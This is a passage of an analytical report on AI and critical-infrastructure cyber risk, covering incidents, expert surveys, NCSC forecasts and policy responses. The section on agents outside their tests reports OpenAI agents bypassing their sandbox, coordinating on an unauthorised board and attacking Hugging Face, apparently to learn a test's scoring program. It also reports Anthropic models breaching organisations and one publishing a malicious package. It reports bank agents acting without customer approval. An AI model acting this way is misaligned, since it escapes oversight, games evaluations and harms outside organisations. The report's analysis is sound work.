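The attackers got in through internet-facing security devices that lacked multi-factor authentication. At the wind and solar farms, they damaged the equipment that connects each site to the grid operator. The operator could no longer monitor or control the sites remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. At the heat and power plant, security software blocked a program meant to erase the computers, and customers kept their heating.

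AI played a small part at most. CERT Polska suspected that a language model had written the core of one file-erasing script, but the attackers used that script on the manufacturing company, and programmers have known how to write such scripts for decades. The investigation found no evidence that AI was used in the break-ins or to cause the damage at the farms, so it would be a mistake to count this as an AI attack on a power grid.

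Investigators also disagree about who carried out the attack. CERT Polska found links to a group associated with Russia's domestic security service, while the security company ESET suspected Sandworm, which Western governments identify as a unit of Russian military intelligence. For a grid operator, this disagreement matters less than the lack of a second identity check, which would have cost very little to add.

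### Flaws that AI found in PHP

PHP is a programming language that runs on the servers behind a large share of the world's websites. In August 2026 the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find two critical flaws in it, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found them independently some weeks later, using the same model and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. An attacker could use the flaws to take over a server without a password (The Korea Times, *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws*, 2026).

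PHP's developers were preparing a fix in private when details leaked online on 20 October, a day before they planned to release the fix. Governments and companies then had to choose between leaving their websites exposed and taking them down. The US National Security Agency told organisations to install the fix at once or go offline.

Many websites went offline. France's cybersecurity agency had local government websites taken down, including one for the Paris police. In the Netherlands, people lost access to DigiD, the service they use to prove their identity to government offices, according to Khaleej Times' *Websites go dark as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026). The Australian statistics bureau's site was temporarily unavailable. These closures were mostly precautions, and a website that is down for a few hours does much less harm than a stolen database, but people who needed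 DigiD that day could not use it.

Reports conflict on whether attackers used the flaws. A Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Govt Websites Go Dark After AI-Discovered Flaw Sparks Security Scramble* (2026), says governments are taking sites offline "as hackers exploit weaknesses". Information Age's *Govt sites go down after AI finds 'critical' PHP vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Australia's cybersecurity centre was "not aware of active exploitation". Both could be right, because the centre described only what it knew when it issued its alert.

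Wiz estimated that PHP runs about 70 per cent of the world's websites. This figure has been confused with the share in danger. In a letter on the website of the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), US senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds cited a CNN report that the vulnerability "could affect up to 70%" of websites. Khaleej Times points out that only sites running PHP on their own servers were exposed, and many large platforms use other languages or could install the fix quickly.

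Wiz's researchers say the weaknesses were decades old, but that showing how to exploit them took a chain of steps "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve". Google owns Wiz, and OpenAI paid for the original audit, so both have reasons to praise AI's part in the discovery. The evidence that the flaws are serious doesn't come only from these companies. A security engineer at the PHP Foundation compared the flaws to Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that set off a similar rush to patch. Researchers found Heartbleed without a language model, so flaws this serious are not new. They may be turning up more often, as the number of vulnerabilities found in 2026 is on course to be roughly double the previous year's record.

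The people using AI were trying to get the flaws fixed, so "AI attack" is an odd name for this. Without the audit, an attacker might have found the flaws first. The danger to infrastructure comes between the discovery of a flaw and its repair. Jason Clinton, a senior security manager at Anthropic, warns in TechCentral.ie that water and electricity operators are struggling to install fixes in time, and that stability may not return for about a year and a half. He advises organisations to block outside access to their most sensitive networks, which is sensible however quickly AI finds flaws, because an attacker can't easily use a flaw in a machine they can't reach.

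### Agents that went outside their tests

Intruders attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI worked out that the intruders had probably been its own AI agents, and it moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

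The agents were supposed to be isolated while taking a cybersecurity test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) concludes that the main purpose seemed to be learning how the test's scoring program worked, rather than stealing the answers.

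The attack compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI and the research organisations METR and Redwood all published reports on it in August, so it has had more outside scrutiny than the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported. The agents' motive is most open to doubt, because investigators have to infer it from what the agents wrote and did.

OpenAI could still contain the agents once it knew about them, so this wasn't a full loss of control. But the delay is worrying. OpenAI didn't discover who was behind the attack until a full week after it ended, and by then the victim had noticed the break-in and told the public.

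On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one used only inside the company, had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April. Mythos 5 had also published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python code, and the package ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident by 9 September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

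The two companies' cases had different causes. The World Internet Conference describes OpenAI's model as bypassing its controls, while Anthropic's models could reach outside systems because the tests were set up wrongly. A careful check of the test setup could have prevented the Anthropic problem. The OpenAI problem calls for stronger barriers and a way to detect when hundreds of agents start cooperating.

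The UK AI Security Institute's live-internet runs took place in the same month, so agents at three organisations went outside their tests within a few months of one another. All three organisations were measuring hacking skill and had told the agents to hack something. The cases show that an agent with a hacking task can pick the wrong target, but not how often agents doing ordinary work, such as handling invoices, would attack a system without being told to.

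Cantwell and Rounds mention a weaker case in their letter. The AI company Cohere reported that Qwen, a Chinese model, had tried to make an unauthorised connection to a server in China during a security test. The senators concede that this does not establish malicious intent. Much ordinary software contacts its maker's servers without asking, and a bank or utility would want to block such connections wherever the server was.

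### The "rogue AI" in the banks

In November 2026, a news report on the senators' letter listed rogue AI disrupting banking services among the incidents that worried them. In the letter itself, the senators told Jay Clayton, the head of President Trump's Super Intelligence Task Force, that banks were dealing with unauthorised AI agents in customers' accounts and sometimes couldn't tell whom an agent was working for. They did not mention disruption to any bank's services.

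*Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026) links the senators' concern to *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article of 22 October that relies on unnamed people familiar with the problem. In most of the cases these sources described, a customer had given an AI assistant a username and password so that it could act for them. The customer has agreed to this, but it breaks most banks' rules, which require people to log in themselves. In other cases, agents seemed to act on their own, for instance by contacting a call centre.

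In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Mills gave the example of an agent that called a bank with a complaint without consulting the account holder. She said that the agents weren't going rogue or draining accounts. In less than a month, people were describing an assistant's complaint as rogue AI disrupting the banks.

People still disagree about how serious this is. Bank executives told Mills that the situation was horrifying. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, replied that most of the activity was "in no way cyberattacks". Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. The banks' security concern is fair, because software with a customer's password can do anything the customer can, but they may also not want other companies' assistants to come between them and their customers. Several banks are moving towards read-only access,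 which would let an assistant look at an account without moving money.

Jones Walker's *The Good, The Bad, And The Ugly Of Banking AI* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes an alleged case in which an agent reset a customer's password, changed which accounts could approve transfers and moved $100,000, "all without full customer approval". The account is second-hand, and "full" leaves unclear how much the customer had approved. If it is accurate, the incident harmed one customer but did not stop the payment system from working.

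No bank had suffered an incident like the one at Hugging Face by 23 November, according to industry sources in Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026). Several banks had nonetheless begun limiting how long their agents could work, keeping passwords out of their reach, and preparing backup plans in case they had to shut one down. The backup plans suggest a risk other than rogue behaviour, which is that if a bank comes to depend on an agent, shutting it down could interrupt the service the bank was trying to protect. All the major US banks already use agents, including in payments.

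### The American outages of November 2026

Banks and many other organisations did suffer disruption that month. On 13 November a communications failure grounded flights across the United States for nearly five hours, and airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights. Over roughly the same ten days, Microsoft's services went down for hours, a software problem at JPMorgan Chase interfered with some transactions, and the National Security Agency had trouble with a classified network.

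People wondered whether the failures were connected. On 16 November Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, told Fox News that an unnamed expert had suggested that AI programs that rewrite their own code might be overwhelming older systems. Mullin thought this "kind of makes sense". Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) notes that he offered no technical evidence. The next day he blamed ageing computer systems in need of upgrades.

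Clayton told a congressional committee on 18 November that these were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes", according to KSL's *Takeaways from Mullin's testimony on cyber outages, the Texas-LSU flight and immigration*. The FBI's deputy director said his agents had found no sign of malicious activity. Mullin was "98%" confident that foreign adversaries had not caused the outages, but that figure was his own level of confidence, not the result of an investigation.

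Investigators know most about the aviation failure. A contractor had installed a router at a radio site in Arkansas, and the installation set off about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. This overloaded a government communications system and affected radio and radar at 17 of the country's 22 main control centres for flights between airports. The company that owns the router's maker said the equipment was working as configured. Something similar happened in the Virginia data-centre events, where devices that each did their job combined to cause a failure. Investigators had not yet explained why the installation caused the overload, but an old network and a new router seem enough to cause such a failure without superintelligence.

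AI may still have had an indirect effect on some of the other outages, because if it finds more flaws, companies have to install more fixes, and each fix could break something. Matishak (2026) reports in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* that officials at the hearing mentioned emerging AI capabilities and increased patching, along with ageing infrastructure. DiMolfetta (2026) likewise reports in *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious* that officials tied the disruptions to routine maintenance and patching.

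AI could cause more outages without any attacker, by finding more flaws and so increasing the number of fixes that companies install. If one fix in 1,000 causes an outage, a company that installs 500 fixes a year would expect an outage every two years, or every year if AI doubled the number of fixes. The general idea is sound, since the CrowdStrike outage began with a faulty security update. But officials have not publicly traced any of the November failures to a fix for a flaw that AI found, and the aviation failure followed the installation of a router. The idea is worth checking against companies' maintenance records, which would show what they had changed just before each outage and why.

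### Physical disruption

Infrastructure bodies worry most about losing power, water or transport, but none of these cases shows that AI caused such a loss.

| Case | What stopped or failed | AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | Remote monitoring and control; power and heat continued | Possibly helped to write one script, used on a manufacturer |
| Monterrey water utility, January 2026 | Nothing in the plant | Found a route towards the plant but could not get through |
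| US water systems, July 2026 | Some places had to boil water or run equipment by hand | Unknown |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Security of the company's computer systems | Agents carried out the attack |
| PHP flaws, October 2026 | Government and other websites, mostly as a precaution | Helped researchers find the flaws |
| US air traffic, November 2026 | Flights nationwide for nearly five hours | No evidence of any |

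In the recorded incidents, the harm was less physical where AI's role was clearer. AI agents certainly attacked Hugging Face, but the attack caused no physical harm. The water attacks and the grounded flights had the most physical effects, but AI's role in them is either unknown or apparently nil.

One possible reason is that AI was not yet good enough at the industrial stage of an attack. This fits the laboratory results, as no model had completed the UK institute's simulated attack on industrial equipment before May 2026. Attackers with that ability may also not have wanted to use it, for example because they were spying on a company's email and had no reason to damage its equipment.

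News coverage can exaggerate AI's part in an attack, but AI may also have contributed without anyone being able to tell. Anthropic could detect the espionage campaign because the attackers were using its service. A water utility sees only the commands that reach its equipment, and these may look the same whether a person or a model wrote them. If the attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no AI company has a record of it either.

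There are also too few cases to be reassuring. If each AI-assisted attack on a utility has a probability p of causing physical disruption, the chance of seeing none in n attacks is

(1 − p)^n

If each attack had a 9.5 per cent chance (p) of causing physical disruption, 30 attacks would pass without any about 5 per cent of the time. Even 30 well-documented attacks without physical disruption would therefore not rule out a risk of nearly one in ten per attack. The number of attacks on utilities in which investigators have publicly established AI's role is closer to one than to 30.

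The July attacks on American water systems could add more to this evidence than another year of news reports. The intruders reached working utilities, and some of the effects were physical. The utilities' logs may help show whether AI was involved, because Claude often made several requests a second in the espionage campaign, faster than anyone can type. Ordinary scripts are fast too, but they repeat prewritten commands. An intruder that reads an unfamiliar controller's reply and sends back a sensible new command within a second is therefore probably neither a script nor a person.

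## Expert surveys and official forecasts

Governments have to prepare for events that have not happened yet. Incident records are little help with this, so officials also use forecasts. Some come from surveys that combine many experts' opinions, and others from security agencies that publish one agreed judgement.

### The Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey in which 272 AI experts rated 24 risks from AI. The experts also rated how vulnerable each sector is, and Hung and colleagues compared those ratings with federal documents.

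A Delphi study questions experts several times and shows them one another's anonymous answers between rounds. In this study's three rounds, experts gave ratings and reasons, and could change their ratings after reading the other responses. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with somebody eminent, and repetition clears up disputes that come only from a misread definition. But the experts mostly learn each other's opinions, so a panel can still converge on a wrong answer.

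Experts rated severity only for the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to late 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy.

They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the second description short to avoid steering experts towards a particular number, so one expert may have imagined strict licensing and another a little more staff training.

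These are the average probabilities of catastrophe for the five risks that experts rated most severe:

| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
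| False information | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the AI's own goals. The two overlap because an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could fall under either. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or states racing each other and releasing unsafe systems.

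Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophe. With mitigations, five stayed above 10 per cent: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12 per cent), and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent).

The intervals are narrower than the real uncertainty. They show roughly how much the average might change if a different group of similar experts were surveyed. If all such experts were too worried or too relaxed, both the average and the interval would be wrong.

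The 18 risks also cannot be added together. If each had a 10 per cent probability, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 per cent (1 − 0.9^18) if the risks were independent, but 10 per cent if they all described the same disaster. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability, and they expect the risks to be correlated.

### Which sectors the experts worry about

Experts considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable of 14 sectors. They were most worried about disinformation and loss of privacy in the information sector, and about fraud, insecure AI and AI system failures in finance. Health care scored 4 out of 5 for several risks, including overreliance on AI. The experts rated farming, manufacturing and hospitality lower, partly because those industries use less AI.

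These ratings measure exposure to harm from AI, so an industry may score low only because it has not adopted much AI yet. They also place utilities in a broad category, so they do not distinguish water from electricity.

Overreliance and unsafe use bears directly on infrastructure. For example, a grid operator might accept a bad recommendation because the model has always been right before. This risk ranked eighth when all the experts chose their top three concerns from the full list, but twentieth when specialists rated severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest two explanations and can't choose between them. People outside the field may overestimate the risk because it is easy to picture, or the severity scale may not capture something they rightly care about.

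### What $100 billion means

The 21.5 per cent figure refers to a loss of $100 billion, not to human extinction. That loss is about $12 for each person alive, and less than the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith's argument for existential risk includes a premise about damage ten times as large, followed by a further premise about permanent disempowerment.

An expert could therefore think extinction practically impossible and still give a 20 per cent probability of catastrophe. For example, a few weeks of failed payments across several large economies might meet the financial threshold without killing anyone.

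The thresholds also aren't equivalent. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also accept that some experts may have focused on financial losses because these are easier to estimate. The published average of 21.5 per cent does not separate deaths, financial losses and political harm.

The method may also produce estimates that are too high. Even with mitigations, none of the 24 risks fell below 5 per cent, including harm to the welfare of AI systems. The severity scale had no category for that kind of harm, and several experts said they were unsure how to answer. Their estimate seems to reflect a tendency to assign some probability to every option more than a considered forecast. If so, the other figures may also be a few points too high.

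Saeri and colleagues write that a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe would be "intolerable" under many risk-management frameworks, but they add that their figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated to real-world frequencies. A regulator who applied a limit designed for dams or reactors to these figures would be treating an opinion as a failure rate. The ranking of risks is more useful, as is the experts' expectation that affordable measures would cut the largest risks by nearly half.

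### Comparing the surveys

Karger and colleagues ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 to forecast much worse outcomes, and described it in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting competitions, had months to argue and revise their forecasts. An event counted as a catastrophe if it killed at least a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, within five years.

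In the autumn of 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals answered a survey by the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports their answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, has since used panels for narrower questions. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), it asked specialists about epidemics that people cause, by accident or on purpose.

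| Survey | Harm | Horizon | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm to society | Late 2025 to late 2030 | 272 AI experts, each rating risks they knew | Mean of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities |
| Tournament, catastrophe | AI kills a tenth of humanity | By 2030 | Superforecasters and AI experts | Medians of 0.01% and 0.35% |
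| Tournament, extinction | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | By 2100 | Superforecasters and AI experts | Medians of 0.38% and 3% |
| AI Impacts | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date given | Published AI researchers | Median of 5% |
| Biology panel | An epidemic that people cause and that kills over 100,000 | One year | 46 biology and biosecurity experts | Median of 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matches a team of virologists at a laboratory troubleshooting test |

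The Delphi figure is about 60 times the AI experts' figure for 2030. As Saeri and colleagues point out, the tournament's threshold was 800 million deaths and the Delphi study's was one million, so both groups could be right. The Delphi study also reports means, which a few very high estimates can raise considerably, while the others report medians.

Differing definitions can't explain the gap between the superforecasters and the AI experts in the tournament, because both groups answered the same questions. Their estimates of extinction risk differed by a factor of eight, and months of debate barely narrowed the difference. The experts know more about AI and the superforecasters have better records of predicting elections and wars, but neither advantage has been tested on anything like extinction.

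Surveys can also attract people who are already worried. An expert has to care about AI risk to spend time on three rounds of questions about it, and many of the Delphi participants became co-authors of the paper. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence the analysis, and the high vulnerability rating for finance does not flatter a bank.

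AI Impacts chose its researchers by where they had published, which is a better way to avoid that problem, but only about 15 per cent of those it contacted replied. People who think the subject is silly may have deleted the email, and some who are very worried may have been too busy to answer, so it is hard to know which way the result is biased.

The same survey shows how wording affects answers. Researchers asked about AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment gave a median answer of 5 per cent. Others were asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10 per cent. The second outcome is one way the first could happen, so it can't be more probable. Mentioning a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

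Wording had an even bigger effect on dates. Researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question asked about every occupation, the date for the same 50 per cent chance was 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so most of that 69-year gap seems to come from the wording. A single percentage or date from such a survey is a poor basis for policy unless officials have also read the question.

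### Britain's forecast for 2028

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged it "highly likely" that criminals seeking money would use AI-powered malware against British power stations, airports and hospitals by 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*.

Other accounts differ. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* says that repeated attacks are "likely" and that hostile states would probably be responsible. The headline of the NCSC's own press release, *Cyber chief*, says Britain is "facing" such attacks within two years and gives no probability.

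The difference between "likely" and "highly likely" matters because British intelligence analysts give each term a numerical range on a scale called the probability yardstick. The examples below are slightly reworded from the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025).

| Term | Probability | Judgement in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95 to 100% | AI will keep making parts of cyber intrusions more effective |
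| Highly likely | 80 to 90% | More states and criminals will get AI tools for intrusion |
| Likely | 55 to 75% | Capable open-source models make it easier to build such tools |
| Realistic possibility | 40 to 50% | Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lag or stay the same |
| Unlikely | 25 to 35% | Attackers will fully automate advanced attacks by 2027 |
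| Highly unlikely | 10 to 20% | None |
| Remote chance | 0 to 5% | Everyone will have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 |

"Realistic possibility" means nearly even odds, a higher likelihood than the phrase suggests. The agency's forecast also applies only if defences fail to improve, so it is partly a warning to improve them.

Accounts also differ on a related forecast, which NCSC chief executive Richard Horne described earlier in 2026 at RUSI, a defence research institute. The forecast was that attackers would use AI against known flaws in old infrastructure technology by 2028. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports this as "likely", whereas ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* quotes Horne as saying "highly likely". On the yardstick, "likely" means a 25 to 45 per cent chance that no such attack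 happens, and "highly likely" means a 10 to 20 per cent chance.

The "highly likely" forecast is only that attackers will use AI, whether or not they succeed. If a criminal gang used AI-powered malware on one hospital's office computers and the hospital restored its files the next day, the forecast would arguably have come true. A power cut is much less probable, and the agency gave no figure for it in that judgement.

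The NCSC's annual review is also restrained about what AI changes. Its chapter on the subject, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), describes AI as unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Horne blamed old and neglected technology more than AI when he launched the review. The agency wants organisations to spend more on security, and outsiders can't check the classified intelligence behind its judgements. But it also says that AI has produced no new kind of attack, which it would probably not do if it were trying to frighten people.

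### Checking the agency's earlier forecasts

The NCSC has published enough forecasts since 2024 to allow a rough check of their accuracy. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, covered the next two years. The NCSC expected AI to help attackers mainly with social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up passwords or access, and thought more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025.

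That was a good forecast. By the agency's 2025 review, attackers had used AI to run fully automated campaigns of targeted phishing emails, according to a summary by the law firm blog Alston Privacy. The best-documented advanced use, the espionage campaign that used Claude, became public only in November 2025. The agency had also expected AI to improve existing methods rather than create new ones. *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, the trade association techUK's summary of the 2026 review, reports that none of the AI uses the NCSC had observed in real attacks enabled a new class of attack.

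In its 2024 forecast, the agency probably underestimated how much AI would help attackers with lateral movement, the stage at which an intruder spreads from one computer to others on the same network. It expected "minimal uplift" for skilled state attackers and none for novices. Within those two years, a state-sponsored group used Claude to map networks and write attack code. Nobody has measured how much faster this made the group's work, but the help was probably more than minimal.

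The agency also openly assumed in that assessment that there would be no significant breakthrough in transformative AI. This limits what the forecast's success can prove, because a forecaster who excludes the most disruptive possibility will seem accurate in any period when it doesn't occur.

In May 2025 the NCSC predicted that the most important development would be AI that helps people find and exploit software flaws. The PHP flaws that appeared 17 months later fit this prediction well, although researchers found them before any known attacker did. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC sent British organisations 110,000 notifications and warnings about them.

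The NCSC's forecast that fully automated advanced attacks were "unlikely" by 2027 is harder to score. The forecast was about what hostile groups would do, and on that reading it has held. People still made the main decisions in the espionage campaign, and no public case shows a hostile group running an advanced attack without human direction. But the NCSC's reason, that skilled people would need to stay involved, now looks wrong. No person directed OpenAI's agents when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and by December GPT-6 Astra was completing a hard simulated attack on its own in every scored run. That month the NCSC itself published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

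A single clear miss would not prove much, because about three in ten of the events the agency calls "unlikely" should happen. A public tally of its past forecasts, sorted by term, would show whether "unlikely" events do happen 25 to 35 per cent of the time.

The forecast that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks should be the easiest to check, but the published counts are confusing. The NCSC's 2025 review counted 204 of 429 incidents as nationally significant, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science research office. For the year to August 2026, ITPro reports a much lower figure of 80 out of 337, or about 1.5 a week. But in April 2026 Horne said the agency was still handling about four nationally significant incidents a week (Reuters, in Daily Maverick, 2026), which would be about 200 a year. The agency may have changed what it counts. Until it explains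 the difference, the figures can't show whether attacks have become more or less serious. They also don't separate attacks that used AI from the rest.

### Forecasters' records

People can score forecasts of phishing within a year or two, but the most serious forecasts are almost impossible to score. Suppose one forecaster gives a 0.01 per cent chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2030, and another gives 0.35 per cent. If this doesn't happen, the evidence favours the first forecaster by 0.9999 ÷ 0.9965, or about 1.003 to 1. Someone who trusted both equally at the start would still have almost no reason to prefer either, even though their forecasts differ by a factor of 35.

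Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI's abilities. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's short-term predictions. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on several standard tests, and superforecasters did so by more than experts.

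The biology panel made a similar mistake. Most of its members expected AI to match a team of virologists on the troubleshooting test only after 2030, but testing suggested that a model had done so in 2025. By the panel's reasoning, the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic should then have been 1.5 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent. The UK's AI Security Institute was also surprised when a model completed its hardest cyber range in 2026.

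This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that dangerous abilities are many years away. It is a weaker reason to raise estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe, because harm also depends on what attackers want, how well defences work and how quickly people respond. A forecaster could be badly wrong about the mathematics olympiad and still be right that societies are hard to destroy. The institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their worry about extinction, so neither pessimists nor optimists can cite their records as proof.

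The Delphi study's forecasts can be tested because its threshold of $100 billion is low enough for such losses to be fairly common, and 2030 is close. If no such catastrophe occurs by then, the evidence will favour an expert who gave a particular risk a 5 per cent chance over one who gave it 40 per cent, by about 1.6 to 1. Saeri and colleagues could make the test fairer by deciding now how they would establish that AI had caused a loss, before anyone knows which answer would suit them.

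## Which evidence changed official minds

Officials often announce a policy soon after an alarming event, but they may have been working on it for months. If evidence changed their minds, the change should come after the evidence, and officials should give the evidence as a reason. Comparing bodies that saw the same evidence and reacted differently also helps. On these tests, the strongest case is the financial authorities' response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Some acts that look like responses to the Hugging Face attack in July 2026 came before it.

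### The letters of 2023 and the Bletchley summit

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, published an open letter asking developers for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Eight days later the British government announced the summit held at Bletchley in November.

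Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, was already interested in AI before the statement, so the dates alone don't show that it prompted the summit. He had met the heads of the same three companies on 24 May, and the government's account of the meeting mentioned "existential threats". In April his government had announced £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models, at first to build up Britain's own abilities and encourage safe adoption. He also wanted prestige for the country, and said in June that it should become the geographical home of global AI safety regulation.

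Sunak did use the statement as an argument, quoting it in a speech the week before the summit, but he also told his listeners not to worry about extinction.

The two letters were news because so many specialists, including people building the technology, were willing to say such things in public. Neither letter reported a new experiment or incident. A minister who can't judge the science has some reason to take the concern of so many specialists seriously, although it gives little idea of how large the risk is.

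American politicians were also asking about infrastructure before Bletchley. ExecutiveGov's *Senators Query White House on Its Efforts to Prevent AI-Enabled Cyberattacks* (2023) reports that Senators John Hickenlooper and Thom Tillis asked the White House on 7 September 2023 how it would protect critical infrastructure from attackers using generative AI. They were anticipating a problem, since the best-documented attacks came more than two years later.

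### Mythos Preview and the financial authorities

Anthropic released Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations on 7 April 2026, saying the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. That same day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of the largest American banks to make sure they were taking precautions, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s AI model scare sparks urgent US warning to bank CEOs*. Reporter.gr's *Στο μικροσκόπιο της Fed το AI «Mythos»* reports that the bank heads were already in Washington for a board meeting. Bessent later called his meeting with them "less dramatic" than it had seemed, according to Fox News' *Bessent says Trump's 'economic fury' is 'suffocating' Iranian regime*.

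Mythos Preview changed the international agenda within days. It dominated discussions at the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). Finance officials had expected the meetings to focus on the Middle East, private credit and government debt.

The FSB's written priorities took longer to change. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, wrote to G20 finance ministers before their meeting on 16 April. The Financial Stability Board's (2026) summary of that letter lists three areas to watch: government bonds, asset valuations and private credit. By the end of August Bailey was also warning about frontier AI, and the Financial Stability Board's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models*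 (2026) calls its effect on cyber risk "the most immediate concern". The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* reads this as the most immediate concern for the whole financial system. In the press release the phrase follows a sentence about frontier AI, so Bailey more probably meant the most immediate of AI's dangers.

Mythos Preview started this change. In April the FSB began collecting information about the model from its members, according to Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). National Technology News' *Global regulators seek Anthropic briefing over AI cyber threats* reports that Bailey then asked Anthropic to brief the members. The agent incidents of July came after both steps and may have added to his concern by the time he wrote in August.

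Officials had little direct evidence. ChinaTechNews' *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve had no access to the model for at least three months after warning the banks about it. Most European regulators couldn't test it either. One European bank executive told the Financial Times that it was "too early to know" whether Anthropic's claims were true. AISI's range tests that April were an independent check, but they don't confirm a claim about thousands of flaws in other companies' software.

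Supervisors had a reason to act without waiting for access. Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank (ECB) said attackers can now perhaps work backwards from a supplier's published fix to the flaw in 30 minutes, a task that used to take weeks (The Irish Times' *ECB summons banks to urge them to fix flaws* (2026)). Suppose a bank takes 14 days to install fixes. If attackers need 21 days to find the flaw, the bank finishes a week before they do. The same bank is exposed for almost the whole 14 days if they need only 30 minutes.

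Elderson's reasoning depends on what attackers could do. At the end of August, The Record noted that companies were issuing more fixes but nobody had yet seen widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws. Financial authorities therefore changed their position in response to evidence of attackers' abilities, before there was much evidence of harm.

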